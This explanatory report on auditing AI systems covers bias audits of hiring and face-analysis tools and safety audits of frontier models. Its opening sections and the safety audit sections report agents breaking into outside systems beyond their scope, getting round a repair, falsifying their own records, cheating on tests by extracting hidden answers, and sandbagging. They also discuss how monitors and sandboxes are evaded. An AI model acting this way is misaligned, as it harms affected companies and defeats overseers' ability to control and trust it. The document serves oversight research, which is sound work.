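Much of what went wrong would be familiar to any computer security team. Environments that should have been closed were open. At OpenAI, many test programs shared one set of credentials, staff saw warnings but did not stop the tests, and one team did not know what another had seen. *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), by the security firm IANS, emphasised this side of the case. Both developers had also turned off safeguards that protect their public products, and both say those safeguards would have detected or blocked the behaviour.

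Anthropic describes its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model does not act as its developers intend. Its models had been told to hack and given false information about where they were, and the company found no sign that any of them was pursuing a goal of its own. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the July attack, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026). If this reading is right, the well-known remedy is to close the connections, separate the credentials and watch the logs.

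Bad server configuration explains how the agents got out better than it explains what they did next. It would not make an agent look for a new way out after someone repaired the server. The Medicare agent had a research task, and no one had told it to attack anything. During the July attack, one agent described the action in its reasoning as "arguably unauthorized", then added that the goal was still a solution. Claude Opus 4.7 continued in all four of its runs after identifying the target as real.

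OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident not only to the company's security but also to reward hacking, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and the agents' habit of adopting one another's goals. OpenAI also found that complex cheating had become more frequent during a training run that helped produce the main model, and that the training had reinforced it. Better network security would make such a model easier to contain but would not remove its tendency to cheat.

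Each company had a reason to favour its own explanation. An operational fault is easier for Anthropic to fix than a fault in its models, and calling the attack a "warning shot" for the world spreads the blame beyond OpenAI. Still, the evidence supports both explanations, since poor security gave the agents an opportunity and their behaviour turned it into a break-in. An auditor would need to check the network settings and test the model to find both causes.

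Auditors cannot simply trust the records of what an AI agent did. METR found that agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, although always on a small scale. Testing for such behaviour is a separate and harder problem.

### Temporary and permanent loss of control

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. He called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The figure of 80 is part of his allegations, which no court had tested. OpenAI rejected the accusations as presented and objected that the suit singled it out for risks the whole industry faces, the Czech news site Volný reported in *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole a pronikla do cizích systémů*.

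Bonta's phrase fits the July attack in its everyday sense, because for several days hundreds of agents were doing something that nobody had asked for and nobody at OpenAI knew about. But Bengio and colleagues use the term for systems outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. OpenAI had such a path, since its staff began stopping the test runs on 19 July, the day they noticed the suspicious activity, and started to contain the damage the next day. Anthropic found no case in which a model had copied itself elsewhere or deliberately tried to escape its test environment.

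Scope violations, in which an agent acts outside the limits its operators have set, are therefore a present concern on three of the four dimensions: existing systems commit them, the effects are immediate, and investigators have documented them. The damage so far has been modest compared with a catastrophe, but it was serious for the people who spent two weeks on repairs at Hugging Face, according to California's complaint.

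Irreversible loss of control is still a forecast. The incidents make some of the steps it would require more believable, because agents cooperated without permission, got around a repair and tampered with their own records. No agents in these incidents kept running after their developer tried to shut them down, and none secured enough money and computing power to operate without it. Permanent loss of control would require those further steps, and probably more capable systems as well.

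People disagree about how reassuring this is. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity, called the attack a major warning shot and said it might be the last one. A more relaxed observer could reply that OpenAI stopped the agents soon after it noticed them and has tightened its controls since, but stopping agents this way depends on staff noticing in time. OpenAI's repair in early July kept the agents off the internet for only about a day after testing resumed, and the company may have taken as long as 54 days to find the Medicare break-in.

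## How do audits find near-term harms, and what have they changed?

The core of a bias audit is comparing many decisions, because discrimination by a hiring tool doesn't show up in a single log entry the way a break-in by an AI agent can. Auditors have done enough bias audits to provide some evidence of their effects, which vary a great deal. After two researchers published an audit of face-analysis products in 2018, all three companies they had named released new versions within months. New York City has required bias audits of hiring tools since 2023, but the requirement has had much less visible effect.

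### A bias audit, step by step

To audit the employer from the earlier example, which uses a language model to rank job applicants, an auditor first chooses which groups to compare, such as women and men. She also chooses which outcome to measure, such as interview invitations, job offers or scores, and what to compare each group with, usually the group that does best. These choices can matter more than the arithmetic. For example, a tool that sends women and men to interview at equal rates can still be part of a process that hires far more men.

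Next she collects the decisions and each applicant's group. The groups can be hard to find out, because an employer may never have asked applicants about their sex or ethnicity, and applicants can decline to answer. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, list data requirements and data reliability among the main problems with audits under the New York law. They work for an auditing firm, Eticas.ai, and studied existing audits while building software to automate new ones.

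Suppose the records are complete. They show that 1,000 men and 800 women applied, and that the employer invited 300 of the men and 180 of the women to interview. The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the most selected group:

- Selection rate for men: 300 ÷ 1,000 = 30%
- Selection rate for women: 180 ÷ 800 = 22.5%
- Impact ratio for women: 22.5 ÷ 30 = 0.75

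A ratio of 1 would mean equal rates. American employers often use the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from 1978 federal guidelines that treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The women's ratio is slightly below that line. Inviting 12 more women would have raised it to 0.8, but equal rates would have required inviting 60 more, so an employer can satisfy the rule and still have a considerable gap.

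The auditor should also ask whether the gap could be due to chance. If sex made no difference to selection, a gap this large among 1,800 applicants would arise less than one time in a thousand. That makes chance a poor explanation, but it doesn't prove that the employer broke the law. Under US discrimination law, an employer can defend a practice with unequal results by showing that it is job-related and necessary to the business.

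### What the ratio leaves out

The ratio covers only the people who applied. If the job advertisement reached mostly men, or its wording put women off, the auditor's data would not include the women who were lost at that stage. The few women who did apply might be unusually strong candidates. If the tool selected them at a higher rate than the men, the audit would show no disadvantage to women.

The choice of period can also change the result. Suppose that in the first three months of the year the employer invited 100 of 300 men but only 20 of 200 women. Without those months, the figures are 200 of 700 men and 160 of 600 women, and the ratio rises from 0.75 to 0.93. The New York law allows an audit to leave out certain periods as long as it discloses the choice, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024). To catch the problem, a reader would have to notice the disclosure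 and suspect that the missing months would lower the ratio.

The ratio also doesn't show whether the tool picks good employees. A lottery would select women and men at nearly equal rates, but it would ignore their ability to do the job. A tool that marks applicants down for gaps in employment might have a low ratio because more of the women had stopped work to raise children. Finding out whether such gaps predict poor work requires a separate study that compares the tool's scores with the later job performance of people the employer hired.

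When a group is small, one decision can halve its ratio, so an auditor can't conclude much from the figure. If eight applicants belong to an ethnic minority and the employer invites two of them, their selection rate is 25 per cent. The ratio of that rate to the men's 30 per cent is 0.83, which passes. If the employer invites only one, the ratio drops to 0.42. The auditor could combine several years of data, but the employer may have changed the tool during that time.

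Averages can also hide a group that sits within two others. In the invented figures below, 100 people from each of four groups applied:

| | Men invited | Women invited | Rate for both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| White applicants | 30 | 36 | 33% |
| Black applicants | 36 | 18 | 27% |
| Rate for all applicants of that sex | 33% | 27% | |

Women are selected at 0.82 times the rate of men, and Black applicants at 0.82 times the rate of white applicants, so both comparisons pass the four-fifths rule. But Black women are selected at half the rate of the most successful groups, and an auditor who looked at sex and race separately would miss this.

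Even with perfect data, people would still disagree about some audit results. Mökander and colleagues point out that fairness has several statistical definitions, many of which are incompatible. Suppose that 40 per cent of the men and 30 per cent of the women have a licence the job really requires. A tool that makes no mistakes will select exactly those people and score 0.75. To equalise the selection rates, the employer would have to turn down licensed men or accept unlicensed women. Someone who wants equal rates and someone who wants equal treatment of equally qualified people can read the same audit and reach opposite conclusions. Mökander and colleagues see this as a reason to be modest about audits but also to do them, since an audit can make such choices explicit.

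### Testing a language model directly

Records of past decisions show that women did worse but not why. With a language model, the auditor can run an experiment. She writes 1,000 CVs and gives the model each one twice, once with a man's name and once with a woman's. Everything else stays the same, so a consistent difference must come from the name. The results might look like this (the numbers are again invented):

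| | Shortlisted with the woman's name | Rejected with the woman's name |
|---|---|---|
| Shortlisted with the man's name | 250 | 50 |
| Rejected with the man's name | 20 | 680 |

The model shortlisted 300 CVs with men's names and 270 with women's, an impact ratio of 0.9, which comfortably passes the four-fifths rule. But the name changed the outcome for 70 CVs, and in 50 of those cases only the version with the man's name was shortlisted. Some of these changes may be noise, because a language model can answer the same request differently on different occasions. Noise should favour men's and women's names about equally, however, so a split as uneven as 50 to 20 would be very unlikely by chance. The experiment is strong evidence that the model treats men's and women's names differently, even though the effect on the ratio is small.

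Audits that change the names on invented CVs also have weaknesses. The invented CVs may differ from real ones, and the employer's instructions to the model may differ from the auditor's. A model can also infer an applicant's sex from a women's sports club or a maternity break, which stay on the CV when the auditor changes the name. Mökander and colleagues note that people continually retrain openly available models and upload them again, so it can be hard to know which version to audit and when.

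An auditor needs a different design for harms that don't involve a comparison between groups. To test a chatbot that people consult when they are in distress, for example, she can write messages that suggest different levels of danger, send each one many times, and ask clinicians to judge the replies without knowing which chatbot wrote them. She can also write as a fourteen-year-old to see whether the chatbot becomes more careful. The clinicians' standard for a harmful reply sets the threshold in this kind of audit, as the four-fifths rule does in hiring, and reasonable clinicians may disagree about borderline cases.

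Rare failures are the main statistical difficulty. If the chatbot gives a dangerous reply in one conversation out of 200, an auditor who holds 100 test conversations has about a 60 per cent chance of seeing none. She would need about 600 to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. A popular service with a million such conversations would produce about 5,000 dangerous replies. An auditor who finds no failures should therefore report how many conversations she tried and how closely they resembled real ones.

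### Gender Shades

The best-known audit of AI products for bias, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), tested three commercial programs that label the person in a photograph as male or female. The programs came from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a Chinese company. The audit did not need the companies' cooperation because it used the services they offered to the public. In the terms used earlier, this was an external audit with black-box access.

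In two existing photo collections that researchers used to test such programs, 79.6 and 86.2 per cent of the people had lighter skin, so a program could do well on them while often failing on darker faces. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built their own collection from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They picked these countries because their parliaments had many women and together covered a wide range of skin types. A dermatologist decided each person's skin type on a six-point medical scale, and the researchers counted the three lightest types as "lighter" and the other three as "darker".

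The programs' error rates in spring 2017 were as follows:

| | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

IBM's program was right about 88 per cent of the people overall but wrong about more than a third of the darker women. Across the three programs, darker women made up 21.3 per cent of the collection but at least 61 per cent of the errors. Comparing only women with men, or only darker with lighter faces, would have understated the problem. The Face++ program did slightly better on darker men than on lighter men, so skin type by itself explains little of its errors.

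To check whether the pattern came from worse photographs published by the African parliaments, Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at the South African portraits, which were of good quality and included people of many skin types. The pattern remained. All of Microsoft's errors in that group were on darker women, 23.8 per cent of whom it mislabelled. As a possible cause, the researchers suggested that skin tone might go along with face shapes or styles of dress and hair that were rare in the companies' training data. None of the companies had described that data.

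The researchers acknowledged that the audit had limits. It used only two sexes because the products did, and the researchers assigned them from names, titles and appearance. Official portraits are also well lit and show people facing the camera, so the programs would probably do worse on ordinary pictures.

### What happened after the companies were named

In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018 to see whether publicity had made a difference. All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the first audit. Their error rates for darker women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, the largest improvement for any group. Overall error rates had also fallen, by 5.7 to 8.3 points, so the companies had not reduced the disparity by making their products worse for everyone else.

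Raji and Buolamwini also tested two companies that the first audit had left out. Amazon's program mislabelled 31.4 per cent of darker-skinned women, and Kairos's mislabelled 22.5 per cent. These error rates were close to those of the three named companies before the first audit, even though its results had been public for months.

This is good evidence, but not proof, that naming companies can change their products. The comparison covered only five companies, and nobody assigned them to the two groups at random. Amazon and Kairos had no earlier result, so they may also have been improving, from a worse start. The second test used the same portraits as the first, so a company could have tuned its program to do well on those portraits without improving as much on other faces. Still, the audit is the most likely reason for the change at the three named companies, because their improvement was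 large and fast, and was greatest for the group the audit had singled out.

A fix of this kind corrects only the problem that the auditor measured. Buolamwini and Gebru had pointed to American police use of face recognition networks that included at least 117 million people, and to evidence that officers searched for African Americans more often than for others. Higher accuracy would reduce mistaken identifications in those searches, but not the number of searches. Improving accuracy may also require companies to collect more images of faces. Mökander and colleagues use this example to show that reducing racial bias can also reduce privacy.

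### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144, enacted in 2021, requires employers that use an automated tool to help decide whom to hire or promote to have an independent auditor test it for bias every year. Employers have had to comply since July 2023. The auditor calculates selection rates, or scoring rates for tools that give scores, and then impact ratios by sex, race and ethnicity. The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website and notify candidates that it uses the tool. Penalties run to $1,500 per violation per day, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

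The law's definition of a tool leaves a large gap. Under the city's rules, a tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached by other means. An employer that gives the model's ranking and a recruiter's opinion equal weight could argue that the law doesn't apply. Employers initially decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools, so someone who finds no audit on a company's website can't tell whether the company is breaking the law or has no tool that the law covers.

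Employers need not act on the outcome of a bias audit, even a very poor one, according to city guidance described in National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*. The employer with a ratio of 0.75 could post the figure, notify its applicants and carry on as before. The rules also leave much to the auditor, including how she gets access to the system, what evidence she collects and how she interprets it, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*.

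In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called enforcement by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection "ineffective". The department relied mainly on complaints and received very few. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 information line with test complaints, 75 per cent of the calls were misrouted and never reached the department.

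The department had also examined the audits that 32 companies had posted and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same material and found at least 17 potential problems. DLA Piper reports that the department had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office about possible violations. National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) reports that the department had an arrangement with that office for technical help, which suggests that staff had access to the expertise but made little use of it.

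The shortage of complaints was predictable, since applicants see only their own rejections. At most, an applicant might realize that a notice or a posted audit was missing.

The Comptroller's review concerns the department's work, and the 17 problems were potential breaches of the law's requirements. The review does not show whether the tools discriminated or whether hiring in New York became fairer after 2023. How well a company audits a tool and documents the audit does not determine whether the tool is fair.

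### Why publicity worked in one case and not the other

Gender Shades and Local Law 144 both depend on publicity. In Gender Shades, Buolamwini and Gebru tested three competing products on the same photographs and reported the results side by side, so a journalist or customer could easily see which company had done worst. Under the New York law, by contrast, each employer posts a summary on its own site, based on its own data and time period. The results are scattered and hard to compare, and few people besides lawyers and researchers have a reason to look for them.

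The measures also differ. Gender Shades checked the program's output for each face against a label, so errors were unambiguous and the companies' engineers could work on reducing them. An impact ratio of 0.75 has more possible explanations. The employer can blame the pool of applicants or defend the criterion, and may be right. The employer may also have bought the tool from another company and be unable to change it.

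A regulator could make up for some of this by collecting the summaries, checking them and questioning employers with poor results. Gender Shades had an effect without a regulator, but the three companies it audited sold products under their own names and had reputations to protect. An employer's customers usually don't see its hiring software, so bad publicity is less of a threat. Where publicity is this weak, a disclosure law needs somebody to enforce it and, probably, a duty to respond to what the disclosures reveal.

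The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including proper routing of complaints, staff training and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) reports plans to add 71 positions to a staff of 450 and create a division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists with an initial budget of $4 million. In September 2026 the department announced a $131.5 million settlement with the delivery company DoorDash over alleged violations of delivery workers' rights. The case shows that the department is willing to pursue large companies, but it did not involve hiring tools. WilmerHale and DLA Piper both advise companies on compliance, so they have a commercial reason to emphasise the risk of enforcement.

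An employer's legal risk from a bad ratio also depends on other laws. In December 2025 New York State wrote into its human rights law that a practice can be discriminatory because of its effects, even if nobody intended them. State courts had already mostly accepted claims based on effects alone, but the change makes the risk clearer for an employer that keeps using a tool after an audit shows unequal results.

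The federal government is moving the other way. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to cases based on unequal effects. In October 2026 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the federal law against job discrimination, sent the White House a final rule withdrawing much of its version of the 1978 guidelines. The commission planned for the rule to take effect in January 2027, according to National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026). Employees could still sue over unequal effects, because that right comes from the Civil Rights Act itself.

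A separate proposal, at an earlier stage, could matter more to auditors because it would end the guidelines' requirement that employers keep data for analysing their selection procedures by race, sex and ethnicity. Together with a plan to drop an annual federal report on the make-up of each workforce, it could remove the main federal duty to collect such data about applicants, though some state and local duties would remain. Where none applied, an auditor could still test a model with invented CVs but might have no record of which real applicants the employer had turned away.

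## How can an audit test whether a powerful AI system is safe and under control?

A bias audit counts decisions that an employer has already made. An auditor assessing whether the coding agent from the earlier example could cause a disaster has to rely on indirect evidence, because hopefully no such disaster has happened yet. She examines what the model can do, how it tends to behave, whether the safeguards around it hold, whether the developer's safety argument is sound, and how the developer runs the model day to day.

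### What the model can do

A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something dangerous, whether or not it tends to. The developer chooses a threshold in advance, the level of ability at which it will add safeguards or hold the model back. Testers then set tasks that stand in for the danger, such as breaking into a practice network, and compare the results with the threshold. If the model fails every task even with expert help, the auditor can worry less about how it tends to behave, because it couldn't do much damage.

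If a model succeeds at a test task, it has the ability being tested, but a failure is harder to interpret. The model may lack the ability, the testers may have set the task up badly, or the model may be sandbagging, which means concealing what it can do. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) points out that harmful abilities a developer has tried to remove can return after further training on a small number of examples. An auditor who can only send prompts might never see these abilities.

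Even a simple-looking score can depend on a judgement by the testers. METR measures how long a task an AI agent can handle. As Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains, it sets more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, and works out the length of task that the agent completes half the time. This is the agent's 50 per cent time horizon. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The result depended heavily on what METR did with such attempts:

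| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None reported |

There is a case for each way of scoring cheating. A model that cheats hasn't done the task, so METR normally counts a failure. But getting around a test's rules is also a skill, and an auditor looking for dangerous abilities may not want to score it as zero. Counting it as a success overstates the model's ability, since finding the answer doesn't show that it can write the program. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which helps explain why the interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. The longest tasks take a person about a day,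 so 270 hours is far beyond what METR can measure with them.

METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that the model was below OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, because other benchmark scores and the long-term trend suggested that its abilities were not far beyond those of other leading models. The inference is reasonable, but OpenAI had supplied the benchmark scores, so the conclusion was less independent than one based on direct measurement would have been.

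### How the model tends to behave

Once a model can do serious damage, its safety depends on how it behaves and on the safeguards that constrain it. To test the coding agent's behaviour, an auditor can give it an impossible task, leave the test file editable, and see whether it rewrites the tests or reports that it is stuck. She can repeat this with other tasks and permissions, and read the agent's intermediate reasoning. A single instance of cheating shows that the agent is capable of it. Finding no cheating doesn't establish that the agent will behave well in real use, because models can behave differently when they recognise a test.

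Even if a model behaves the same way everywhere, auditors can easily miss rare failures, as in the chatbot audit. Suppose the agent passes 300 independent tests in a row. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which drops to 5 per cent when p is about 1 per cent. The auditor can say with 95 per cent confidence that the agent fails no more than about 1 per cent of the time, but that still allows up to about 10,000 failures in a million similar uses. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but 300 passes aren't enough to establish that.

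To make the upper bound ten times smaller, she needs ten times as many tests:

| Tests without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

These figures also hold only if the tests are independent and resemble real use. If the 300 tests are small variations on five scenarios, she learns very little from them about a sixth. Casper and colleagues point out more generally that, without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a system the auditor sees only from outside.

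Rare, severe failures are much harder for an audit to detect than frequent ones, even if the expected harm is the same. Suppose one failure happens in 1 per cent of uses and costs $100, while another happens once in a million uses and costs $1 million. Both cost an average of $1 per use, but 300 tests have a 95 per cent chance of revealing the common failure and only a 0.03 per cent chance of revealing the rare one.

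Frequent failures also leave records, such as thousands of past hiring decisions. An auditor has no records of a failure that has never happened, and she can't test the agent on a real power grid. She has to build a simulation, which may lack whatever would trigger the failure. Severe failures may also happen together, because copies of a model share its flaws and can influence one another, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. The risks from a million uses are therefore not necessarily independent.

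### Searching for hidden behaviour

An auditor may be able to overcome some of these limits by looking inside the model for the cause of a failure. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might flatter its users' political views. An auditor working from outside can only collect conversations and look for flattery. With access to the model's internal activity, she could check whether that activity represents the user's politics at all. If it doesn't, she has stronger evidence that the chatbot won't adjust its answers to suit the user's politics.

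Researchers can test how well auditors find hidden flaws by planting one in a model and asking people who don't know what it is to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran such an exercise at Anthropic in 2025, using a model they had given a tendency towards reward hacking and trained to conceal it. Three of the four teams found the hidden objective, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026). This shows that auditors can sometimes uncover an objective that a model conceals, but it is weak evidence about which kind of access they need, because four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from the effect of skill. The exercise also did not include harmless models designed to look suspicious, so it did not test how readily auditors raise false alarms.

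*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could identify AI models that hide their abilities. The team came from the UK AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic. One group prepared five models. Two hid their abilities on some tests, and the other three were harmless but had odd habits meant to mislead the auditors. A second group, of three or four people, had 160 person-hours to work out which was which. They could read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity, but they classified only one model correctly. They missed one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly judged all three harmless ones to be sandbagging.

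The auditors then had another 80 person-hours, during which they could also train the models. This time they got two out of five right, which was still worse than guessing. Training was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Training on a single correct example of how to answer a test question brought out the sandbagging models' full abilities, but training sometimes improved the harmless models too, so an improvement did not prove a model had concealed anything. An auditor who only needs to know how capable a model is could train it first and measure it afterwards, without determining whether it was sandbagging.

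The exercise had only one team of auditors, and both sandbagging models came from the same base model, so Taylor and colleagues could not estimate how often auditors would fail in general. They also deliberately trained the models to underperform. This is a reasonable way to imitate a dishonest developer, but models that start sandbagging without their developers intending it might be easier to catch.

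### How much access helps

Sheshadri and colleagues compared different tools by giving them to the same investigator, which was not possible with human teams. The investigator was an AI agent, so they could run it 16 times for each model and set of tools. They tested it on 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring one country's interests. After each investigation, the agent made ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and the researchers counted the investigation as a success if any guess was right.

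Using ordinary chat, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool, a black-box method, raised this to 58 per cent by having a second AI model write many varied pieces of text for the model under investigation to continue. White-box tools, which read or alter a model's internal activity, did less well. They raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest group of models, but lowered it slightly on models with stronger training against confessing. One tool, meant to make models more honest, reduced overall success to 22.3 per cent. The altered models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads.

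Finding a clue was often easier than understanding it. One planted behaviour resembled the coding agent's cheating. When a programming problem was impossible, the model wrote the expected test answers into its code and presented this as a complete solution. A white-box tool picked up signs of programming problems and their formats, but the investigator then asked generic questions about puzzles and code and did not find the cheating.

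These results weaken but don't refute one of the arguments Casper and colleagues made in 2024, that access to a model's internals helps auditors find problems. The investigator was an AI model that often used its tools badly, and a human expert might find more with them. Some of the successful black-box tools also need more control over the model's input than the public gets in a chat window.

Besides letting auditors read a model's internals, Casper and colleagues want them to be able to train the model, which was the most useful method in Taylor and colleagues' exercise. They also want auditors to have what they call "outside-the-box" access to code, training data, documents and the results of internal tests. With this access, an auditor can avoid repeating the developer's tests and can trace a problem to the decision that caused it.

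By contrast, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats black-box access as the necessary minimum and stresses that it gives direct evidence of how the actual system behaves, works for any kind of model, and carries less risk than deeper access. The two positions are compatible, because the minimum may not be enough for a severe risk. Casper and colleagues also want audit reports to disclose the auditor's access and methods, so that readers can judge how much confidence to place in a clean result. Brundage and colleagues propose formal grades for this, called AI Assurance Levels.

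### Do the tests measure the right thing?

A sceptic can object that all these tests lack validity, meaning that they don't measure what they are meant to measure. METR itself believes that the prompts around a model and the exact wording of a task can change how often the model cheats. If so, a cheating rate depends on the test as well as the model. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in the blind exercises, where a behaviour planted by narrow training may be easier to find than one that develops by itself. Nobody can check tests meant to predict AI catastrophes against a set of real ones, the way car makers can check crash tests against real crashes.

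The objection is strongest against precise scores and reassuring results, and weaker when a system fails a test. If an agent breaks out of a practice environment, the developer has a problem to fix, even if nobody can say how often it would happen elsewhere. Auditors can also make results less dependent on a test's wording by varying it, and they can test their methods on planted flaws before relying on them.

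Some evidence now comes from outside the laboratory too. METR reported in June that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour. In July this model was among those behind the attack on Hugging Face. METR's tests had detected the tendency to cheat a few weeks before it did real damage, but METR had not predicted an attack on another company, and one case can't validate a method.

### Whether the safeguards hold

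Auditors test an AI system's safeguards by attacking them. Safeguards include training a model to refuse dangerous requests, filters that block certain inputs and outputs, monitors that track what an agent does, and sandboxes, which are closed environments meant to isolate an agent from other systems. An auditor might try to get forbidden instructions out of a chatbot, or let a capable agent try to reach the internet from inside a sandbox.

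An audit works best when it tests each safeguard separately. When a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, an auditor with only black-box access can't tell whether the model refused or a filter blocked the answer, as Casper and colleagues point out. The difference matters if the developer later uses the model without the filter, for example inside the company. It matters even more if the developer publishes the model's weights, because anyone can then leave out the filter and undo most of the model's safety training with a small amount of further training. For its June evaluation, METR received both the final GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version.

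An auditor who tests each safety layer separately also needs to know how the layers connect, because a single fault may defeat several of them. If a sandbox, a monitor and an emergency stop each fail once in 100 attempts, multiplying those rates suggests that all three will fail together once in a million attempts. That figure is correct only if the failures are unrelated. If one stolen password can defeat all three, the real figure could be closer to one in 100.

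Since July 2026, OpenAI has kept the clusters where it trains frontier models disconnected from the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that teams of its strongest models continually try to escape or to contact agents the company has isolated them from. This is a demanding test because the attackers are about as capable as the models inside. If they fail, OpenAI learns that the barriers have held against these attackers so far. A more capable model could still get through, so the company has to repeat the test as its models improve. An outside auditor would also want to know whether the attacking models were really trying or were sandbagging.

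### Reviewing the safety case

Test results alone don't establish that a system is safe. In a safety case, the developer makes a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and other dangerous industries later adopted them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed them for developers of the most capable AI systems, but not for companies that build products on those systems.

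For the coding agent, the main claim might be that it will not cause severe harm if the company's engineers use it for the next three months. The developer could support this with three narrower claims:

- The agent can't reach systems outside its permissions. The evidence is a series of failed attacks on the sandbox.
- If it tries, a monitor will notice. The evidence is the share of staged attacks that the monitor caught.
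- Staff will then stop it in time. The evidence is a set of timed drills.

An auditor looks for gaps between the evidence and the claims. For example, the monitor may have caught every staged attack because the same people designed the monitor and the attacks, or it may rely on logs that the agent can edit. The drills may have taken place on weekday afternoons, when the right engineer was available. The auditor should also ask what the argument leaves out, such as harm the agent could do while staying within its permissions.

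A safety case gives outsiders something specific to disagree with, which a list of test scores does not. But it can't be stronger than the evidence behind it, and a well-organised argument can make weak evidence look better. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for safety cases that only rubber-stamp a decision. They also report that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks safety cases harm people's reasoning and would prefer developers to concentrate on collecting evidence.

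Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering and law, think safety cases are a sound method but that AI researchers have adopted it badly. In their view, AI developers mostly argue that a finished model is safe to release because they tested it and found no serious problem. Aircraft engineers also rely on tests, but they base their case for safety on decisions made throughout the design as well. Feakins and colleagues think a proper safety case for AI would likewise start before training. In it, a developer might explain how it changed the training to limit a model's knowledge of chemical and biological weapons.

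The comparison with aircraft is limited because an engineer can explain what each part of an engine is for, whereas many of a large model's abilities emerge from training without anyone designing them. Still, developers make choices during training that affect safety. For example, METR praised OpenAI for not training GPT-5.6 Sol on the content of its written reasoning, since a model penalised for revealing bad intentions there may learn to leave them out. Testing the finished model would not reveal that choice, but developers could record it in a safety case.

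In late September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* moved in the direction Feakins and colleagues recommend, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines would have developers store agents' records where nobody can alter them and pause a run automatically when a monitor detects dangerous behaviour. Developers would also track how often models recognise that they are being tested, and set a rate at which further progress would be blocked.

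OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power may be hard. The September guidelines cover training but not the later use of a model inside or outside the company. In November OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases, and that its Safety Advisory Group and a committee of its foundation's board may review and oversee its decisions about safeguards. Those bodies can catch mistakes, but they are part of the organisation whose safety argument they are checking.

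### Reviewing decisions and internal use

Some evidence exists only inside the developer, such as who approved the coding agent's passwords, which alerts staff dismissed, and whether the monitors cover every copy of the model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for deception, adds that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model.

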